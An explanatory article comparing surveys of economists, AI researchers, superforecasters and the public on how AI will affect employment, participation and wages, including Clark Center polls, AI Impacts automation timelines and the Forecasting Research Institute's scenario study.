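# How economists, AI experts and forecasters predict AI's effects on jobs: the surveys compared

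## The expert groups, the measures of work, and the Clark Center polls of economists

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence on how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, because most of the effects lie in the future. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls prominent economists on short statements. Katja Grace and colleagues ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave the same questionnaire to economists, AI experts, practiced forecasters and the public. The results are hard to compare because the surveyors asked different people about different things.

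As of April 2026, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

### Who the experts are

Economists study how firms and workers respond when a technology makes some tasks cheaper. They know the history of automation and the obstacles that slow it. For instance, some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centers and the time businesses need to integrate new tools. But few economists have special knowledge of what AI systems will be able to do in 2030.

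AI researchers and the staff of AI companies see the technology earlier and more closely, but their work does not train them to predict hiring or wages. Company staff also have a commercial interest in how powerful their products seem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The survey by Grace and colleagues covers academic AI researchers, while the "AI experts" in the FRI study are AI policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

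Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, such as those who finished in the top 2% in a given year of ACE, a tournament that the US government funded. They may know little about AI or labor markets, but they are practiced at turning mixed evidence into accurate probabilities.

### What the forecasts measure

A machine that can do a bookkeeper's job puts the bookkeeper out of work only after an employer buys it and reorganizes the office around it, which can be years after the machine becomes capable of the job. A forecast that machines will be able to do every job by some date is therefore compatible with a wide range of forecasts about how many people will have jobs on that date.

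Job loss can also show up in two different statistics. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, and in the United States it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 600 work and 26 are looking for work, so participation is 62.6% and unemployment is 4.2%. If AI eliminates 30 jobs and all 30 people look for new ones, unemployment rises to 8.9%. If none of them look, unemployment rises only to 4.4%, but participation falls to 59.6%. In both cases, 570 people have jobs. An economist who expects the second outcome can predict job losses and still truthfully say that AI will not raise unemployment much.

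The last distinction is between unconditional forecasts, which take account of everything the respondent believes, including how fast AI will advance, and conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. Two economists can agree about how the economy responds to AI and still give different unconditional forecasts. Suppose both expect unemployment of 10% if AI advances very fast and 5% if it does not. If one puts the chance of very fast progress at 20% and the other puts it at 70%, the first expects unemployment of 6% on average and the second expects 8.5%.

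### How a Clark Center poll works

The Clark Center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), is part of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, it regularly polls more than 80 economists, divided between a US and a European panel. In May 2026 the US panel listed 45 economists, nearly all of them professors at a few leading universities. Membership changes slowly, and 33 of the 45 were already on the panel in 2017.

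The Center sends the panel a proposition, usually one sentence long. Each panelist chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. Panelists also rate their confidence on a scale up to 10 and may add a short comment. They may instead choose "no opinion". The Center publishes the answers under the panelists' names and charts them twice, first unweighted and then weighted by confidence.

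Weighting answers by confidence can change a result considerably. In an invented panel of four economists, two agree, with confidence 2 and 3, one disagrees, with confidence 5, and one is uncertain, with confidence 10. Counting them equally gives 50% agreement. Weighting them by confidence gives 25%, because the two who agree supply 5 of the 20 confidence points, while the uncertain economist supplies 10.

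### The May 2026 poll

In May 2026 the Clark Center asked the economists on its US panel whether they agreed with three statements about AI's effects over the next ten years. The first was that use of AI would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that, weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of respondents were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed.

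In their comments, the economists gave different reasons for hesitating. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley thought it was too early to know, since past innovations had not raised unemployment, "but this time could be different". Eric Maskin of Harvard was sure that many jobs would go but did not know how many new ones would replace them. In a comment on the Clark Center poll page, Daron Acemoglu of MIT argued that the effect depends on choices that AI companies and other businesses have yet to make, and that a "pro-worker" path for the technology exists but they are not pursuing it.

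Other panelists doubted that unemployment was the right measure. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth noted that labor-displacing technologies have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation more likely, as workers whose skills had become obsolete dropped out of the formal labor market. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected unemployment to rise in countries where wages are rigid, and wages to stagnate or fall in other countries.

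The panelists were more willing to take a position on pay. When asked whether AI would hurt the earnings potential of "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers", 4% strongly agreed, 47% agreed, 36% were uncertain and 13% disagreed. Iván Werning of MIT, who stressed low confidence in the guess, reasoned that AI acts much like an increase in the supply of skilled labor, and more supply tends to lower the price. Acemoglu was uncertain, writing that there is little evidence outside coding and that skilled workers who lose their jobs may adapt by taking jobs from less skilled ones. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth thought harm was possible in theory but saw no sign of it in the early empirical work.

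The third proposition, that AI would make the returns to investment in education substantially more uncertain, drew the most support, with 9% strongly agreeing and 60% agreeing. It is also the easiest of the three to accept, because a panelist who doesn't know how AI will affect jobs has good reason to agree.

### Earlier Clark Center polls on robots and AI

The Initiative on Global Markets (2014) ran the first poll in the series that February. The votes in the Clark Center's *Robots* show a near-consensus that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago remarked that if it had, then after two centuries of automation "almost no one would be working anymore". However, the Washington Examiner's *Economists* reported that one-third of the economists agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for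 stagnant median pay.

In September 2017 the Clark Center asked economists, in its poll *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, whether they agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase the number of workers in advanced countries "who are unemployed for long periods". When responses were weighted by confidence, 43% agreed or strongly agreed, 31% were uncertain and 26% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

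| US panel | Proposition, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Automation has not historically reduced US employment | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| September 2017 | Robots and AI will substantially increase long-term unemployment | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Late 2025 | AI will substantially raise growth in income per person within ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| May 2026 | AI will substantially raise unemployment rates within ten years | 9% | almost two-thirds | 25% |
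| May 2026 | AI will hurt the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years | 51% | 36% | 13% |

*Shares are weighted by confidence and combine ordinary and strong answers. Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100%.*

Differences in wording probably explain most of the apparent fall, from 43% to 9%, in agreement that machines will cause unemployment. AI improved greatly over the nine years between the two polls. The 2017 proposition began "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed", which ruled out two of the main ways an economy absorbs displaced workers. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin, who answered the same proposition on the European panel, objected that this "loads the question in direction of unemployment". The 2017 proposition also covered robots and had no time limit.

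Individual panelists' comments support this reading. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed in 2017 with high confidence, but added that suitable institutions and retraining could significantly mitigate the effect. In 2026, with no such restriction in the question, he wrote that AI would eliminate many types of jobs and likely open up many new ones. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed in 2017, and in 2026 expected higher productivity to lead to more employment over time. Non-response also had a small effect, since the only panelist who strongly agreed in 2017, Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, and the only one who strongly disagreed, William Nordhaus of Yale, did not answer the 2026 questions.

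Panels elsewhere answered the same proposition quite differently. The Chicago Booth Review reported that the European panel was divided, with nearly a quarter uncertain. The Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel* asked Australian economists about a version that replaced "advanced countries" with "Australia", and 58% disagreed, 24% were uncertain and 18% agreed. In a plain head count of the US panel, 21% had disagreed and 38% agreed. Economists in the two countries are trained in much the same way, so the gap may reflect local conditions and the changed wording more than disagreement about technology.

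Surveys less often repeat a question word for word. The Clark Center polled its US panel on high-skilled earnings and returns to education in 2023, and used the same wording again in 2026. Without the 2023 totals for comparison, the panelists' comments are the best guide to what changed. In 2023 Acemoglu wrote that higher education would most likely remain protected from AI, and that the burden of uncertainty would fall on less educated workers. By 2026 Acemoglu described "huge uncertainty about the labor market and jobs" that would affect education even if skilled workers came to no harm. Acemoglu's view of skilled workers' earnings changed less. In 2023 Acemoglu said the evidence did not show AI taking over skilled tasks, and in 2026 that it showed this only for coding.

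Late in 2025 the Clark Center asked both panels about economic growth. *AI and Growth* shows them almost evenly split between agreement and uncertainty, with few disagreeing. The Center also asked the European panel whether unemployment would rise substantially in the US and Western Europe within ten years, and it asked the US panel nearly the same question the following May. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics said that theory and data offer little support for a link between productivity growth and unemployment. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought history was "not necessarily a guide this time". Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected labor force participation to fall.

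### Other polls of economists

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed 120 economists and labor market experts in July 2026, though only 70 to 100 of them answered several of the AI questions. Asked about US employment over the next year, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The bar for a negative answer was much lower than in the Clark Center poll, since a panelist who expected a trivial loss of jobs would be counted in the 52%, and this makes the result sound gloomier by comparison. On average, the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of the year and stay there until mid-2027.

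The two panels broadly agree about pay. In Indeed's survey, 57% of respondents expected AI to put at least slight downward pressure on the wages of college-educated workers within a year, and 34% expected this for workers without a degree. The respondents disagreed about which occupations would lose jobs. Software development, for example, ranked high both among the occupations they expected to lose the most jobs to AI and among those they expected to gain the most.

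Two older polls asked about jobs in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports that most members of a panel of European economists thought AI unlikely to affect employment rates in high-income countries over the coming decade, while the rest split between higher and lower unemployment. Two years later, 47% of chief economists in a World Economic Forum survey expected net job losses from AI, according to Scoop's *Chief Economists Warn Global Growth Under Strain From Trade Policy Shocks* (2025). Economists may well have become more worried each year, but these two polls and the Indeed figure can't establish that, because they come from different panels answering different questions.

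### How much the Clark Center format can reveal

The economist Jason Potts, commenting on the 2017 proposition for the Economic Society of Australia, called the poll "somewhat of a Rorschach test about political economy priors", since "substantially" and "for long periods" are so open to interpretation. Since September 2022 the Center has used "substantial" for an effect large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". The definition gives no number, and for an unemployment rate it is not obvious whose behavior is meant. On most readings, "substantial" would cover both a rise from 4% to 6% and Amodei's 10–20%, which would be a social emergency.

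The point of comparison in a poll question can also be unclear. When the Clark Center asked its European panel in 2023 whether AI would increase growth (*AI and Productivity Growth*), Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona answered that growth would certainly be higher than without AI, but not certainly higher than in past decades. John Vickers of Oxford assumed when he voted that the Center meant the first comparison.

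The meaning of "uncertain" is a bigger difficulty, given the May 2026 result, because a panelist who chooses it may have no view or may have thought hard and put the chance of a substantial rise at 45%. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth explained his "uncertain" vote in the 2023 poll by saying he was "reasonably certain that the answer is we don't know". In 2017 Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, and her vote made up about a sixth of the weighted uncertain total. So the two-thirds figure does not show that two-thirds of the economists had no view. It also does not show what probability they would give, which matters because even a 20% chance of mass unemployment would justify preparation. In the FRI study, economists gave numerical estimates instead.

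The propositions also do not specify how capable AI will become. Acemoglu said he took "use of AI" to mean current design and deployment practices. A panelist who expects machines to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2036 was in effect answering a different question, and the totals combine both kinds of answer.

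## AI researchers' forecasts of full automation

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led a series of surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Unlike the Clark Center polls, these surveys cover what AI will be able to do and when, and include no questions about employment or wages.

### Three surveys, from 2016 to 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) answered. A second survey, in the summer of 2022, drew 738 respondents, 17% of those invited. The third, in October 2023, went to authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the third survey's results. It appeared as a preprint in January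 2024 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) and in a journal in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

The questionnaires define full automation in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than a person can. Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

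### How the answers become a date

Each respondent supplies three points that link a year to a probability. A random half state how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half state the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). The researchers then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every future year. They average all the curves year by year, and the "50% date" is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

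Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 95%, a 55% and a 0% chance of arriving by 2060. The average is 50%, so the group's forecast date is 2060, even though the researchers disagree sharply.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

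The choice of curve matters much less. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the gamma curve badly misses at least one of the three points for more than 15% of respondents. But replacing it with a curve that passes through all three barely changes the group's date. Adamczewski also found that many respondents give FAOL almost no chance of arriving by 2100 while many others are nearly certain it will, so the average describes neither view well.

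### The forecasts

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

*In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.*

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. In the previous six years, the HLMI date had moved by only one year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the newcomers.

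Before answering the FAOL question, the respondents who received it estimated when each of four jobs could be automated. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. By 2023 all three dates had moved later, to roughly the mid-2030s for truck drivers and retail salespeople and to some time after 2050 for surgeons. The date for AI researchers, the fourth job, had moved earlier but was still the latest of the four.

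The surveyors also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Computing and mathematics is the respondents' own field, and they may well understand how hard their work is to automate, but people in most professions probably think their own work is hard to automate.

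### Why "every job" comes so much later than "every task"

In 2023, the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could still need a person. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause.

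The surveyors chose at random which question each researcher got, so the gap does not come from a difference between two kinds of researcher. Nobody answered both questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the wording alone explains the gap, and neither date is reliable to within several decades.

However, the questions also differed in that only the HLMI one told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI date is therefore conditional on there being no such disruption, while a respondent who fears a major war or a halt to research would put FAOL later. If this were the main cause of the gap, the HLMI date would be a better guide to what the technology allows, and the FAOL date to what will happen. But researchers would have to think such a disruption very likely for it to add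 69 years.

The lead-in questions are a more promising explanation. Respondents who have just named the job they expect to be automated last can't easily predict that all jobs will be automated before that one is. The HLMI respondents may have given early dates because they didn't think of jobs that are hard to automate, in which case the FAOL date deserves more trust. But thinking about those jobs may also have focused the FAOL respondents on the distant future and made them too cautious.

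Other forecasts from 2023 suggest that people give later dates when they have a specific, difficult job or task in mind. Respondents expected surgery to be automated later than a separate group expected every task, including surgery, to be automated. Respondents also expected AI to need until 2050 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, three years after the forecast date for AI that can do every task.

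The preprint by Grace and colleagues adds two explanations that came from testing the questions on volunteers. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". In that case the HLMI date is mostly about office work, and the FAOL date is the relevant one for plumbers and nurses. Others may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. Their FAOL answers would then come closer to answering the question economists care about.

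The HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ mostly in the distant future. Their 10% dates are only ten years apart, but the gap widens because so many respondents think some occupation will take a very long time to automate. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come and extrapolated at the same pace. By this method, the median area reached human level in 19 years, which is closer to the HLMI forecast. This only weakly supports the earlier HLMI date, because success in one area of research doesn't imply success in all of them.

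Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, using the median respondent's probability instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled figures summarize the forecasts more fairly than either date alone, and readers rarely see both dates. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cite the preprint, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier one.

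### Who answered

In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers invited responded, so the results could be skewed if those with strong views were more likely to take part. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that this rate is normal for such a large survey, and that a similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part, the organizers paid respondents $50 each and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

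Grace and colleagues also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Industry researchers, highly cited authors and people in Asia were less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a fully representative sample might have produced a slightly earlier date. The gap was much larger in 2016, when respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

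Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have driven the results, but many of the forecasts are quick guesses by people who specialize in something else. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates, and Grace and colleagues accept that the large effects of question wording are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

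### Milestones that AI has since reached

In 2023 the respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, and gave 33 of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The two tasks they expected to take longest were both in mathematics. They expected AI to routinely prove new theorems fit for the top journals by 2045, and to solve a famous open problem without further human input by 2050.

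Grace and colleagues note that the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, an early sign of fast progress in mathematics. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so this was a much smaller feat than either milestone.

AI has already reached some of the easier milestones. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so within months of its launch in late 2022. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, or fine-tune a language model, without help. AI can probably do both already.

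Writing essays and code takes no physical skill, so AI's success at these tasks is little evidence of when it will be able to perform surgery or drive trucks. Respondents expected wiring a new house to become feasible for AI in 2040, later than any other physical task in the survey.

The published forecasts are now three years old. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to be out yet. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent estimates from computer scientists. Its revised timelines are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

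### From automatable work to lost jobs

These forecasts are about whether machines will be able to do a job, not how many workers they will replace. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave roughly even odds that machines would be able to replace surgeons within 50 years. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) wrongly presented this as a projection that half of surgeons' roles may be automated in that time.

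Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about employment when they asked how much concern was warranted about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. In 2023, 47% of respondents said substantial or extreme concern. Some may have thought this outcome likely and others improbable but terrible, and the answers don't distinguish between the two.

Two other surveys asked more directly about jobs. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked experts in AI and robotics, as well as non-experts, which occupations were at risk of automation, and the experts considered fewer at risk than the non-experts did. The median date for HLMI was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his robotics experts, which Grace and colleagues regard as very close to their own 2016 result. In a 2018 survey of AI practitioners by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent expected machines to be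 able to do 60% of the tasks people are paid to do within ten years. A share of tasks is more useful to an economist than a date for full automation, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks employers would hand over to machines or what the workers would do instead.

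## One questionnaire for economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), unlike the Clark Center and Grace and colleagues, asked for numerical forecasts about both AI and employment. All four groups forecast the same US statistics for 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then under three scenarios for AI progress.

### How the study worked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the one by Grace and colleagues. FRI paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour and the superforecasters $60, for five to ten hours. Members of the public got a flat $30, later raised to $40, so they had less reason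 to take their time.

For each statistic, respondents gave a middle estimate that they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. For the main statistics, they also gave a low figure that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, and a high figure that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low. They explained their reasoning in writing, and FRI offered prizes for the best explanations. Respondents saw past values of each statistic on the screen, which may have drawn some forecasts toward those values.

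The researchers then checked the answers for consistency. Someone who forecasts 60% participation overall, for example, can't also forecast 55% in all three scenarios. FRI invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them and dropped some of the answers that were still inconsistent. For participation in 2050, this left answers from 60 of the 69 economists but only 258 of the 401 members of the public, so the public's results describe its more careful respondents.

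### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not employers use it. A capability counts only if an AI system can do the task about as reliably as a professional, and for no more than the professional's pay.

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.
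- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and a company could replace nearly all its customer service staff. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. It can compress years of research into months or days and run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Robots can do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people.

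Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at that time. The wording of this question has caused some dispute. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% probability, AI experts 16.1%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. AI experts thought it only slightly more likely than economists did, and less likely than the public did. Answers varied much more within each group than between groups. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Economists considered the moderate scenario the most likely, giving it 47.4% on average.

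The scenarios end in 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. A "rapid 2050" forecast describes the economy 20 years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks, while a "slow 2050" forecast allows 20 more years for AI to catch up.

### Participation and unemployment

FRI's main measure of work is the labor force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
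|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

*Median forecasts of US labor force participation. These figures, and the other medians from the main study in this section, come from the detailed results tables in the appendix of the FRI paper. The paper's text and charts sometimes differ slightly because of weighting and filtering.*

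In the rapid 2050 case, the three expert groups' medians are within one percentage point of each other. All three groups expect a large change by historical standards. The annual participation rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. They still expect more than half of adults to be working or looking for work two decades after machines surpass people at most tasks.

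The unconditional forecasts are closer to the present level partly because economists think the rapid scenario is unlikely. Their median forecast for 2050 is 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Because they give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, this 4.2-point difference lowers the expected rate by only about 0.6 points.

Economists also expect employers to adopt AI slowly, even in the rapid scenario, which would leave most of AI's abilities unused in 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 62% in 2050.

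The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. For participation in the rapid 2050 scenario, economists' median low estimate was 45.5% and their median high estimate was 61.0%, which is close to today's rate. When FRI combined the economists' individual probability distributions, there was roughly a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45% in that scenario. A quarter of superforecasters gave middle estimates below 36%.

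Economists expect unemployment to change much less. Their median forecast is 5% for both 2030 and 2050, and 6% for both years in the rapid scenario, up from 4% at the start of 2025. This fits what several Clark Center panelists expected, which was that displaced workers would leave the labor force instead of joining the unemployed. Multiplying the median participation rate by the share of the labor force with a job gives a rough employment rate. In the rapid scenario, about 52% of adults would have jobs in 2050 by the economists' forecasts and 50% by the AI experts', down from 60% in 2025.

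The median economist and AI expert also thought unemployment was unlikely to reach the 10–20% that Dario Amodei has warned of within five years. The median economist saw a 10% chance of unemployment above 7.8% in 2030, and a 10% chance of it exceeding 9.9% if AI progress was rapid. The AI experts' figures were only slightly higher, at 8.3% and 10.8%, even though about half of them worked for AI companies.

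Participation can fall without people losing jobs they wanted to keep, and the statistic doesn't show why it fell. In their written explanations, economists often mentioned workers who would drop out because their skills had become obsolete. But they also pointed to an aging population, and one thought fast progress might "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure".

### Where economists and AI experts part

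The two groups make nearly the same unconditional forecasts. Both expect 5% unemployment in 2050 and workers to receive about half of business output, down from 55.5% in 2025. Their forecasts differ more when they assume rapid AI progress.

| Rapid scenario, 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Labor's share of output | 45.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
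| Annual GDP growth | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Median household income | $100,000 | $95,000 | $103,000 | $99,000 |

*Median forecasts. Labor's share is for businesses outside farming, and household income is adjusted for inflation.*

AI experts expect a faster-growing economy in which workers get a smaller share. They forecast a median household income in 2050 of $96,000 unconditionally and $95,000 in the rapid scenario, so the typical household would gain nothing from rapid progress. Economists forecast about $93,000 unconditionally and $100,000 in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, economists expect 11% unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 in 2030, and AI experts expect 14%.

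These gaps are uncertain because each median comes from only 40 to 65 people. The 95% confidence interval for the median unemployment forecast in the rapid 2050 case runs from 5.0% to 8.0% for economists and from 5.6% to 10.0% for AI experts. The two groups' intervals also overlap for labor's share and GDP growth, though for growth only between 3.5% and 4.0%. The AI experts also disagree among themselves, with the middle half of their unemployment forecasts ranging from 5.0% to 13.5%.

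On policy, the widest split is between economists and the public. Most people in both groups support retraining for displaced workers (71.8% and 78.5%), but only 13.7% of economists support a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Which occupations grow and shrink

FRI divided the workforce into 43 groups of occupations. Each respondent ranked ten of them by expected growth between 2025 and 2030 and marked which would grow and which would shrink. Economists were most optimistic about personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They were most pessimistic about general clerks and other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers.

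These rankings changed little when respondents assumed rapid progress. The researchers also found no relationship between the answers and a measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. One possible reason is that economists were forecasting employment, which also depends on aging, demand and trade. Another is that each person judged only ten occupations, which left about 16 economists per group, too few to detect anything but large differences.

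The forecasts for broad sectors are based on more answers. In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service work to grow from 46% of the labor force in 2025 to 57% in 2050, and skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from 13% to 8%. They expect business and analytical jobs to stay at about 20%. But a smaller share of adults would be in the labor force, so the number of business and analytical workers per adult would still fall by about one-seventh.

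Other groups expect a steeper decline in office work. AI experts expect its share to fall to 18%, and superforecasters expect it to fall to 16%. Only the public expects care and service work to shrink, to 42%.

### Who answered

FRI invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. The researchers then removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which was much shorter, had a response rate of 15%. Superforecasters were easier to recruit because FRI already knew them, and 38 of the 54 it contacted took part.

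Only two of the 69 economists surveyed came from the "well-known" group that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) invited, which consisted of Nobel laureates, current and former Clark Center panelists and highly ranked authors. Of the 69, 63% had never published in one of the field's five top journals, and 42% had fewer than 1,000 citations. FRI's summary for general readers calls the respondents "leading economists", which overstates their prominence. Less famous economists may forecast just as well, but the results don't show what the most prominent ones think.

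The economists who took part also differed from the full group FRI invited. Sixty percent worked in Europe, compared with 41% of the invited group, and 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57%. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America. The most heavily weighted economist counted 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

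Reweighting lowered the economists' median for participation in the rapid 2050 case from 58%, the same as the public's, to 55%. As FRI points out, this shift is small next to the economists' own uncertainty. But it is larger than any gap between the three expert groups' medians in that case, so their close agreement depends partly on the weights.

Economists who agree to spend a working day on a survey about AI may think differently about the subject from colleagues of the same age and continent who decline, and the weights can't correct for that. FRI did not reweight the other groups, and it says their results describe only the people who took part.

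### The "10 million jobs" figure

In its paper's abstract, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) attributes around 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI in the rapid scenario. The economists' median forecast for labor force participation that year is 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over outside institutions and the military, and 4.2% of that population is about 11 million. FRI rounds this down to 10 million because the estimate is imprecise.

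The researchers also compare the 4.2 points with the total fall in participation they would expect, which is 7 points, from 62.0% in February 2026 to 55.0%. AI would account for 60% of that fall, which FRI describes as "roughly half", and aging and other trends for the rest.

This figure applies only if the rapid scenario happens, and economists gave that a 14% chance. It isn't a forecast that AI will eliminate 10 million jobs. It also includes people who leave the labor force, including any who retire early because they can afford to, but not people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work. Adding these job seekers would raise the total to about 12 million, based on the economists' unemployment forecasts of 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one.

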